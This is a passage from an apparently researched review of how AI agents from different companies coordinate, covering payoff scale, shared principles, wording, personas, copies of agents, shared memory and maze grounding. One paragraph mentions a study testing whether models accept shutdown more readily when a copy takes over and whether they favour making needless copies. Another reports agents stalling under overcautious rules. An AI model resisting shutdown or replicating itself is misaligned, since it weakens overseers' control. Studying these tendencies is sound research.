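Six of the ten pairs among the five models had negatively correlated responses to the scale of the penalties. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen was slightly less cooperative at ordinary sizes than at tiny ones. The largest changes came at the smallest scales. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if their instructions called them selfish than if they called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative.

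The study cannot distinguish between several possible causes. Fractions below 1 are rarer in text, and models process them differently. The story in the prompt also stayed the same while the numbers changed. Models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes, and companies' post-training may matter too.

A prisoner's dilemma tests willingness to cooperate when interests conflict, and no model played another, so the results are not direct evidence about agents that share a goal. Cobben and colleagues found that even stating payoffs as numbers made models more self-interested in such games. But if the same sensitivity carried over to the lamp, two agents could behave differently because one had read its payoffs in dollars and the other in thousands of dollars. A developer who tested a pair at one scale would then have little assurance about how it would behave at another.

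### Written principles that developers could share

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text about coordination, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's instructions. Like the training rules that researchers had earlier proposed for self-driving cars and other agents, it states general principles without referring to any particular game.

Their handwritten version tells an agent to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether an equally good code could replace the one it plans to use, or whether two players could swap the roles it has assigned. Both lamp codes fail this test. With this instruction in their prompts, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every pairing of the later round. Worked examples of good play from three other games were less reliable. They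 raised the average for mixed pairings from 2.9 to 4.8, but Grok 4.5 as Alice still averaged −1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The principles did less for programs, as the average scores show.

| Game | Best possible | Safe option | Programs from different companies | The same, with the principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 10 | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ten rounds with levers | 100 | 50 | 25 | 36 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 10 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
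| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |

Programs often changed in response to the text but still failed in situations their authors had not planned for. In the lever game with the red arrow, the principles led the models to consistently choose the lever worth 1.01, although the text has no rule for ranking competing cues.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the principles. They discouraged the code in which A means 1 and C means 2, although nearly every model would have understood it. They also lowered the scores of agents playing one move at a time in the ten-round game. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 with itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 83, because players learn the right answer after each round and can settle on a code. With the principles, both played safe in every round and scored 50. They gave up the chance to learn from each other, and the view that agents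 can simply adapt depends on that learning.

Excess caution can also stop agents from acting. In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses, with a loss of 1,000 points, if both stay on it for too long. One of them has to go first, but the principles forbid choosing that player arbitrarily. Grok's rate of failed games rose from 14% to 30% because its copies kept waiting for each other. Its average score still improved from −150 to −16, because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse. Hayler and colleagues argue on similar grounds that too much caution is better than too much confidence.

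They also searched for better wording by having GPT-5.4 repeatedly edit several short drafts, keeping the versions that helped separately written programs work together in Cat & Dog and the bridge game. The final text was about two thirds shorter than the handwritten one. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten text did, and brought modest gains to programs from different companies.

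Some of the benefit doesn't depend on everyone adopting the text. If Alice removes the wall, she earns 5 with any Bob who names the animal he sees. A cautious Bob has less influence, because if Alice has already used the lamp, declining to guess earns only 0.5. Agents that act first therefore have the most to gain from such principles, even when their partners lack them.

A ban on arbitrary codes treats every convention as if the partner were as likely to misread it as to understand it. That assumption is roughly right for the lamp but badly wrong for A and 1. A better rule would let an agent use a convention whenever the chance that its partner will understand it exceeds the threshold set by the payoffs. But the agent would have to estimate that chance, and its estimate could be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were each confident that their own reading of the lamp was the natural one.

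## How wording, language and persona change an agent's choice

To predict whether its partner will understand a convention, an agent has to consider the partner's instructions as well as its model. Each company writes its own instructions and persona for its agent, possibly in its own language. Two models could therefore inherit the same default from human text and still fail to match because their instructions lead them to different choices.

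### The cost of reading different instructions

Suppose an agent chooses X 90% of the time under one description of a task and Y 90% of the time under another. Two agents given the same description match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two agents given different descriptions match with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, well below the 0.5 they would reach by tossing coins.

In a matching game, sensitivity to wording does harm only when the partners read different instructions. When they read the same words, it can even help, because agents with no preference would match only half the time. The cultural prompt that Aharon and colleagues tried helped in this way when it told both players that they came from Nottingham.

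How much harm differing descriptions do depends on the strength of the inherited default. In the example, an agent with no default chose X at odds of 9 to 1 after one description and 1 to 9 after the other. The table shows the same effect on agents that already favour X, with their odds multiplied or divided by nine.

| Chance of choosing X with neutral wording | With wording that favours X | With wording that favours Y | Match when partners read different wordings |
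|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 75% | 96% | 25% | 27% |
| 95% | 99% | 68% | 68% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 92% | 92% |

If wording works like this, most differences in instructions will not stop agents from following a nearly universal convention such as README, but they will override a moderate preference for "utils" over "helpers".

### The same rules in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, measured a shift of about this size. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote in which every living person chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, while those who choose B survive only if at least half of everyone chooses B. The first wording began by promising survival to anyone who chose A. The second gave only the result of each majority. If most people choose A, those who chose B will die, and if most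 choose B, everyone will survive. The rules are the same except in an exact tie, which the second wording doesn't cover. Each model, working alone, answered each version 20 times.

The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second. Excluding refusals and unclear answers, the shares are 4.5% and 76.5%, so the second wording raised the odds of choosing B about 69-fold. The odds differ 81-fold between the two descriptions in the example above. The next table shows how often two valid answers drawn at random would match.

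| Models | Both read the first wording | Both read the second | One reads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 91% | 64% | 26% |
| Claude | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT | 84% | 65% | 27% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 55% | 58% |

Every valid answer from the Claude and Mistral families was A after the first wording and B after the second. Valid answers from a Claude agent and a Mistral agent would therefore always match if both read the same wording, while those from two Claude agents given different wordings never would. The wording hardly affected the DeepSeek models, but they also agreed with one another less.

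A group would lose the most members if some read one wording and some read the other. If everyone read the first wording, 4.5% would choose B and die. If everyone read the second, more than half would choose B and nobody would die. If half the group read each wording, about 40% would choose B, which is too few, and everyone who chose it would die.

The vote is not a pure matching game, since A is safe whatever other people do. Wang and Zhang also told the models to answer as a living person among all of humanity, so the choice involved no particular partner.

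### Layouts and stories

Even the layout of an agent's instructions can change what it does. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with instructions that described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when this description was a paragraph of plain prose, but only 23.0% of the time when it was a descriptive bullet list.

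The researchers also varied the game's wording and the way they displayed earlier rounds. In one version, the two options became "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of variation produced.

| Model | Layout of the persona | Wording of the game | Display of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 19 | 6 |
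| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

For three of the four models, the layout of the persona mattered most, which a developer could hardly have predicted. Gemini's changes in the last two columns were small enough to be chance.

The change from prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, compared with 27 points on average against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. Claude and Gemini also reacted more strongly when they played their own copies, while DeepSeek reacted less. A likely reason for the larger effect is that each agent responds to what the other did in the last round, so a slightly less cooperative start can lead both to defect.

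*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) varied the story around a single round of the same dilemma. A Llama model wrote 100 stories for each combination of topic, setting and relationship between the characters. The stories described the consequences in words, without a payoff table. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then each made one character's decision. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral acquaintances 61% and with enemies 44%.

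In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the setting was real and 37% when it was imaginary, and the other two models showed a similar drop. But across all the stories, GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both settings. The effect of a detail can therefore depend on the rest of the story, which makes it hard to predict. Some of the variation may arise because a model that writes a dilemma without numbers may not keep the incentives the same from one story to the next.

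The three models tended to respond to the stories in the same way. Robinson and Burden report an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.514, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the models' average rates of cooperation, this corresponds to two models making the same choice on the same story about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This supports the view that shared pretraining data makes agents compatible, provided that partners read the same story.

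Presenting the same game as a different story does not always change an agent's choices much. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model decide, over 15 rounds, how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. When the researchers rewrote the rules as a story about neighbours investing in a community project, Llama 3.3 70B's average contribution went from 18.7 tokens to 18.8.

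OpenAI's o1-mini was less steady, contributing five tokens or fewer in 69.3% of cases with the original text and 45.7% with the story. The story rate was lower than in any of six other runs where the researchers changed the payoffs or the starting tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues still count this as the same basic behaviour because o1-mini remained far less cooperative than Llama. They ran the story version only once per model, so chance may explain part of the difference.

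Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, also found little change when they recast the prisoner's dilemma as a plane crash whose survivors had to decide whether to hunt together. The models still cooperated at a high rate, and when asked, they identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. But recognising the game does not reliably stop the story from affecting a model's choice. In Robinson and Burden's experiment, choices varied just as much when the models named the prisoner's dilemma in their reasoning.

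### Personas

The persona a model is given can affect its choices more than which model it is. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested this with a trust game in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*. A sender with 12 points gives some of them to a receiver, the experimenters triple the gift, and the receiver returns as much as they like. ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard each played with no persona, with a selfish persona and with an unselfish persona. The table shows the share of their points that senders gave away in the one-round game.

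| Model | Selfish persona | Unselfish persona |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% |

Across all the games, changing the persona altered choices about 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model. The ratio depends on the personas the researchers picked, and "selfish" and "unselfish" are opposites that directly concern how much to give. Two companies' ordinary personas, such as a friendly assistant and a brisk one, should differ less. The models date from the winter of 2023–24, and each played both sides of the game in one conversation.

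Personas can also make agents disregard their payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two options, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured the harmful choice, in that if all four players made it, none could gain by changing alone. With personas, the models almost never reached that outcome, even when they could see every payoff. Without personas but with visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B never did.

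In the other 41 scenarios, the payoffs favoured the green choice, and removing the personas could make stable outcomes less common. Without personas, Qwen2.5-32B reached a stable outcome in 96% of runs when it had to infer the payoffs from the story, but in only 17% when it saw them in a table. A persona presumably told each player which role to take, so the table mattered less.

The wording of the personas also mattered. Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote seven versions, which produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario. Some versions also told the agents to give more weight to their payoffs, so the variation does not come from style alone. All four models were small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and larger ones may follow payoffs more closely.

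### Language

Hayler and colleagues found that coloured lights and a German translation changed how Qwen3-14B played the game with the lamp. In February 2025, Buscemi and colleagues tested four models, each playing against itself, in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin. Native speakers corrected the machine translations, so translation errors are a less likely cause of the differences.

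One of the games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. A match gave 10 points to the player who preferred that option and 7 to the other. All four models cooperated more in French than in the other languages. Mistral Large's results varied most between languages, while Llama 3.1 405B behaved much the same in all of them.

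In the first of the ten rounds, before the agents could adapt, Mistral Large, Llama and OpenAI's model tended to choose the opposite option from their copies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched its copy more often. By the last round Claude nearly always matched, but Llama still mostly failed to.

This game is an exception to the rule that only differences between partners do harm, because the agents match only if one insists on its own favourite and the other gives way. If both insist or both give way, they earn nothing. Two selfish agents should therefore do badly, and Buscemi and colleagues found that coordination dropped sharply when agents had a selfish personality. A selfish agent and an accommodating one could match every time, though the selfish one would always earn more.

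### Partners with different instructions

Most of these experiments provide little direct evidence about agents from different companies, because both players had the same instructions. In an earlier paper by Ye's team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the two agents had identical configurations. These results therefore show how a shared layout affects a pair's choices, but not what happens when one agent reads prose and the other reads bullets. The agent reading prose might lead the other to cooperate, or it might start defecting in response to the other.

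Most of the experiments also test willingness to cooperate when interests conflict. A selfish persona is directly relevant to whether an agent shares points, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one folder name to another. Arbitrary choices might depend less on persona than on small details such as the order of the options, which affected how often models matched in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios.

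A few experiments gave partners different personas. Buscemi and colleagues paired a cooperative agent with a selfish one in the prisoner's dilemma, and the selfish agent exploited the other, which received higher penalties. When they told one agent that it was Adolf Hitler and the other that it was Mahatma Gandhi, the first consistently betrayed its partner and the second consistently cooperated. The four players in the environmental scenarios also had different personas, but they usually coordinated well in the 41 scenarios where the payoffs favoured the green choice. Human writing often describes how governments, activists and citizens respond to pollution, so the agents may have learned from it how these roles fit together. Different personas need not harm coordination when agents share that knowledge.

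The closest test in a matching game is by Rocca and colleagues, who gave two copies of a model different professions. The copies usually failed to match on the expected word when neither was told the other's profession. However, they had different information, not different descriptions of the same facts.

No published experiment seems to have given two partners differently worded versions of one matching game. Such a test would take little compute. In a single round without communication, each player chooses independently, so researchers could test each model alone on each wording and calculate how often any two would match. Cobben and colleagues calculated the success of mixed-model pairs this way. Researchers would need to run actual pairs only for repeated games, where the partners' reactions to each other can enlarge or shrink the wording's effect.

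## Situations that only AI agents face

People have written about votes, dilemmas and shared projects for centuries, so a model has many examples to draw on in those situations. But an agent can also face situations that no person has been in. Its partner may be an exact copy of it, or dozens of identical agents may have to decide which one acts. It may find strangers' notes in what it takes to be its own memory, or its operator may copy or restart it halfway through a job. If human writing contains no usual way of handling these situations, two agents can't learn the same one from shared pretraining data.

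### A partner that is an exact copy

Identical twins are the nearest human precedent for an AI agent dealing with an exact copy of itself. But twins have separate memories, and neither can count on the other to make the same choice. An exact copy is much more likely to choose the same way, though exact copies are rarer than one might expect. Kundu and colleagues note that both agents need the same underlying model, compressed to the same degree, in the same scaffold and with the same instructions.

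If two such copies face the same choice and always give their most likely answer, their answers will match. This is more complicated when the copies have different roles. In Cat & Dog, the game with the lamp and the wall, Alice has to choose a signal and Bob has to interpret it. Knowing that Bob is a copy helps Alice only if she can work out how she would read a lit lamp in his place.

Hayler and colleagues tested whether models can do this. If a model has a consistent idea of which code is natural, it should be able to use the lamp with itself and score 10 every time. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the same language model played both roles. Before this change, GPT-5.2 playing Alice removed the wall in about 75% of cases, which guarantees 5 points. Afterward, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the lamp on regardless of which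 animal it saw. If Bob always guesses, that strategy averages about 0.25 points.

The news about their partner also led two smaller models that had played safely to take more risks. When the animal was a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95% of the time, but now did so about half the time. As Bob, they guessed more often instead of declining. They acted as though they had a settled idea of the natural code, but their choices showed no consistent convention, and they became no more compatible.

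In the naming games by Ballestero and colleagues, similar news substantially changed what the models wrote about the other player in their reasoning, but again did little to help them match.

### Giving up points for a copy

Other experiments test whether a model treats a copy of itself more generously. They study cooperation, in which an agent gives up a private gain for the benefit of the group. The lamp game tests coordination, since its players have no private gains to give up and fail only because they use different codes.

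In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had two models play a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the players split it equally. Each point returned 0.8 to the player who gave it, so a selfish player should give nothing. But if the other player is certain to make the same choice, each point returns 1.6, and even a selfish player should give everything.

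The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. In fact, GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3 235B. The table shows how much more or less each model gave per round, on average, when told it was playing itself.

| Model | Both players told to put the group first | Both players told to maximise their own points |
|---|---|---|
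| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 |

The pattern did not hold after small changes to the experiment. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round, the average change was never more than 1.3 points. GPT-4o and Claude mostly gave less to a supposed copy, whatever their instructions. In a final version, four real copies of one model played together. When told to put the group first, Claude and Llama gave more if they knew they were playing themselves, by up to about 2.5 and 1.5 points a round. A model's belief about its partner can therefore change how much it gives, but the direction depends on the wording, the number of players and the model. The models seldom mentioned in their reasoning that they were playing themselves,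 and Long and Teplica could not explain the effect.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Instead of telling each model whether the other player was a copy, they gave it a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to that player. When they did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They switched fully to cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

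Some models assumed that the other player would match their choice with a probability equal to the score, and would otherwise defect. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Under that assumption, with a score of b, cooperating earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. Most of the models cooperated only at scores higher than that.

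This reasoning is controversial among philosophers. Evidential decision theory lets a player treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Under causal decision theory, a player considers only what their choice causes, and so should defect even against a perfect copy. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way. Human writing therefore covers partners who think alike, but writers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and different companies' models have taken different sides.

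The models also largely ignored where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from one of ten tests, two of which were die rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that those two were uninformative, and even they sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

The results of Kundu and colleagues are a warning for developers who want to tell agents how often two models have matched, so that the agents know when to rely on a convention. An agent might trust the figure even if it came from choices unlike the one it faces. However, the study tested willingness to cooperate rather than agreement on a convention. In the stag hunt, which is closer to pure coordination, the score affected the models mostly when it was low.

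### Many identical agents choosing who acts

When two people try to take the same task, they usually settle it by rank, by who is closer or by who moves first. Two pedestrians who step the same way soon get past each other because they differ slightly in timing and temperament. Identical agents may have no such differences, so if they choose the same task, each may revise its choice in the same way and conflict with the other again.

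Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this the symmetry trap in *Theory of Scene*. In their main test, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. Some targets had to go to one agent alone, so if both chose the same one, neither got it. Others required both agents at once. When the researchers removed randomness from the agents' answers, the agents completed none of the games in which they had to divide the targets. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the names did not indicate which agent should take which targets.

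Randomness helps, but only up to a point. If both agents draw from the same probabilities over eight targets, they choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time, which happens when all eight are equally likely. With six, four and two targets left, the best possible chances are 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2. The chance of dividing all eight without a collision is therefore at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

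This limit applies to any model at any level of randomness, as long as both agents use the same probabilities. The randomness also makes the agents worse at choosing the same target when a target needs both of them.

The table shows how often pairs collected all eight targets in time, with different instructions about how to reason.

| Instructions | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
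|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Work out a division from the scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Predicting the partner did not solve the problem, because an agent that predicts its copy mostly repeats its own reasoning. In a related analysis, these predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both agents needed the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. The third row uses Hayler and colleagues' principles, which rule out arbitrary divisions of roles and so leave an agent no way to split the targets.

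The instructions in the last row, by Yuan and colleagues, tell each agent to work out which targets need one agent and which need both. Each agent then orders the targets and takes the share that belongs to its role. For example, the Leader might start at the top of the list and the Follower at the bottom. The names "Leader" and "Follower" are now useful because both agents apply them to the same list. This depends on the agents choosing the same order, which copies do readily. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agents with different styles of reasoning may divide the work differently, although repeated steps give them chances to converge.

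Agents can also notice a problem but freeze instead of solving it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten Qwen3 agents made guesses towards a common goal. The feedback seemed contradictory to each agent because the others kept changing their guesses too. The agents often recognised that the group was oscillating, but could not find a way to stop it.

Some tasks only require agents to avoid one another, such as each naming a different letter. Two agents choosing letters at random would clash one time in 26, or about 4%. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of the same model clashed far more often than that across their naming tasks, but clashed less when told to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random. Making the models' answers more random also reduced clashes, but led to fewer matches when the models were trying to agree.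 Shared habits are a handicap when agents must differ, so models from two companies may do better together than two copies of either.

### A memory that strangers share

An agent may share storage with other agents without knowing it, and may find unsigned entries there. People who share an office whiteboard or a laboratory notebook can also use one another's work without meeting, but they know that others write there and can often tell who wrote what.

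In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model work on short arithmetic problems in each trial. Two of the copies each had half of the same problem. In one trial, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could see the other's number, so each needed the other's result to get the correct answer, 34 × 39 = 1326.

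All four agents could save and read notes in a store that their instructions described as part of their own workspace. Nothing told them that other agents existed, but the instructions did tell them to check the workspace again before submitting an answer. The researchers ran about 50 trials per model, or 100 for two of the Gemini models. A colleague who had not seen the original system then rebuilt it from a written protocol and repeated the experiment. The table gives percentages of valid trials.

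| Model | An agent read another's note | The same, in the replication | Both partners got the answer | The same, in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | – | 68% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-5 nano | 92% | 84% | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53% | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
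| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The replication has no result for GPT-5.4 because the model often put several commands in one reply, which the software rejected, leaving only one valid trial. The same problem invalidated many of GPT-5.4 mini's trials, so its lower rate in the replication is hard to interpret.

Abrahamsson and colleagues trace the differences, which did not follow model size or price, to two habits. One is whether an agent writes down its intermediate result. In the original experiment, the partners running GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano did so in every valid trial, those running Claude Sonnet 5 in 9 of 50 trials, and those running Gemini 3.7 Flash in none.

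The other habit is looking at the store again after a partner has written something. When the researchers removed the instruction to check again, the number of trials in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note fell from 50 to 1 out of 50 in both versions of the experiment. Every partner still looked once at the start, when the store was empty, but almost none went back.

Agents that saw another agent's note in a list nearly always read it (493 of 501 trials). They seem to have treated it as a value they needed for their task, without wondering who had left it. Of the 381 partners in the original experiment that read another agent's note, only 21 mentioned anyone else in their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra also wrote notes just as often when the researchers gave each agent a private store that no other agent could read. The agents were compatible because their note-taking habits happened to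 suit one another, although none of them was trying to coordinate.

The task also named the two halves C_A and C_B, so each agent knew what to look for. The colleague who rebuilt the system also ran a version whose instructions invited agents to save values under names of their own choosing. In that version, GPT-6 Astra's partners got the answer in only 13 of 50 trials, although other settings had changed too.

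In that version, GPT-5 nano often saved its notes under generic names such as "calc" and "temp". This shared naming habit did damage because the store could hold only one note under each name, so later copies overwrote earlier ones. In 61 of the 76 cases where an agent read another's note, it was looking for its own. None of GPT-5 nano's partners solved the problem.

### Copied or restarted in the middle of a job

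An agent that restarts without its earlier context may not know that there was an earlier agent, and the earlier one may have had no warning that it should leave notes. The nearest human precedent is a nurse taking over a ward at the end of a colleague's shift, but both nurses know that the change is happening and have been trained in what to pass on.

Abrahamsson and colleagues ran a test that resembles a restart, though they designed it for another purpose. They put the missing halves into the store before the agents began, with nothing to show who had written them. The partners then got the answer in at least 48 of 50 original trials for each of the four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. So a restarted Gemini 3.7 Flash would probably use any notes it found, but the instance before the restart might well have left none. On longer jobs, scaffolds can solve this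 by saving the record automatically.

Copying an agent has no close human precedent. Two colleagues may both believe a task is theirs, but they do not share every memory up to that morning or the same plan for the next step. If an operator copies an agent just before it sends an invoice, both copies may send it. Telling them that they are copy 1 and copy 2 helps only if they agree on which one should continue, as with the Leader and the Follower.

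Agents may also disagree about whether a copy of an agent is the same agent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asks models whether an identical deployment elsewhere is the model itself, and whether they would accept shutdown more readily if that deployment took over their work than if an unrelated model did. It also tests whether a model favours making a copy that would not improve the work. The answers could matter for coordination, because an agent that regards its copy as itself might leave a job for the copy to finish, while an agent that regards it as a stranger might start the job again.

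### Reasoning by analogy and new training text

Agents can sometimes coordinate without a ready-made convention by reasoning from similar cases, which supports the optimistic view, but only if they choose the same analogy. Treating the shared store as an ordinary notepad, for example, was often enough. In the lamp game, however, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 used different analogies and read the same lamp in opposite ways, and human writing supports both readings.

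Better reasoning might still lead models to the same answer where one argument is stronger than the others. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. If this trend continues, future models might agree on how to treat a copy of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. Better reasoning would not help them agree on what a lamp means, because no argument favours either code.

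The gap in human writing is also closing, because people now write a great deal about AI agents and developers can train models on that writing. Kundu and colleagues warn that publishing their test may make it less valid once models become familiar with it. But that familiarity could help models coordinate. A model that has read about the lamp game may know to remove the wall and expect its partner to know this too.

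However, the new text is not yet consistent. Under the principles by Hayler and colleagues, agents should avoid arbitrary divisions of roles, while the method by Yuan and colleagues depends on making one. If two agents had each learned a different approach, one might hold back while the other took only its own share, leaving half of the targets uncollected. Models' training data also ends at different dates, so an agent may follow a convention that its older partner has never read about.

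## Whether different models understand each other's messages

Agents without a shared convention can still agree on one by talking, if they take words to mean the same things. Psychologists call the process of making sure that they do "grounding". Two studies have tested grounding by giving each of two agents half of the information the pair needs and letting them talk.

### Two halves of a maze

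In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on mazes. Each maze was a 6 × 6 grid with walls in 30% of the cells, and the shortest route usually took 7 to 9 steps. Two agents each had a map with a random half of the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could move only one step at a time, and only when both agreed. Their instructions did not specify how to describe a cell or a move.

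If the shortest route has a steps, and the pair's last valid position is b steps from the goal, then

score = (a − b) / a

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. A language model extracted the route from each conversation. The researchers' software then interpreted the route under many coordinate systems and kept the highest score, so pairs seldom lost points just for using unusual notation.

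Each model also attempted the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. Half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with the half-maps. But nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve the mazes alone, but when paired with copies of themselves, o3 scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 mini only 0.39. Larger models did not always do better, since Grok 3 scored 0.41 and the smaller Grok 3 mini 0.90.

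GPT-5 scored 0.99 when paired with a copy of itself, and its score fell little even on 10 × 10 mazes. Models have improved since these tests, so the strongest ones of late 2026 would probably find the task easy. The instructions may also have exaggerated the gap, because they told agents that the game was timed and to hurry, which gave them a reason to skip checks.

### Rows and columns

In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5). The first agent reported that (1,2) was open, meaning row 1, column 2, but did not say that it put the row first. The second agent put the column first, so it read (1,2) as column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall. The cell the first agent meant was hidden on the second agent's map.

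Every sentence in such a conversation can be good English. The start and the goal have the same coordinates in both systems, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. Reports about other cells may not reveal it either. If 30% of cells are walls, two random cells are both open or both walls about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a misread report is correct by luck more often than not. The agents may make several moves before anything looks wrong.

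Both agents used a standard system. Mathematicians give the row first for an entry in a table of numbers but the horizontal position first for a point on a graph, and models have read many examples of both. As with the lamp, human writing contains both conventions but gives no way to choose between them. The two agents were copies of the same model, so different training did not cause the clash. A model that knows both systems can start with one in one conversation and the other in the next.

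A careful opening message prevents the problem. When o3 sent the first message, it gave its coordinate system and its own position, asked for the information it lacked and proposed a next step. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols on the map meant, but gave neither a coordinate system nor a clear starting position.

Davidson and colleagues had language models label conversations from 53 pairings of agents. Each pairing got a grounding score from 0 to 1, based on whether and how early the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them. Pairings with higher scores did better in the mazes (correlation 0.69). Planning more than three moves ahead also went with better results, but only when the agents had grounded their maps first. The researchers controlled for model strength, but they had assigned the strength levels themselves, so some of the link between grounding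 and performance may reflect stronger models being better at both.

### Mixed-model pairs in the maze

If models from different companies often misunderstood each other, mixed pairs should do worse than each model does when paired with a copy of itself. The table compares four models from different companies. The last column gives the midpoint between the two models' scores with their own copies.

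| Pair | First model opens | Second model opens | Average | Midpoint of own-copy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Grok 3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
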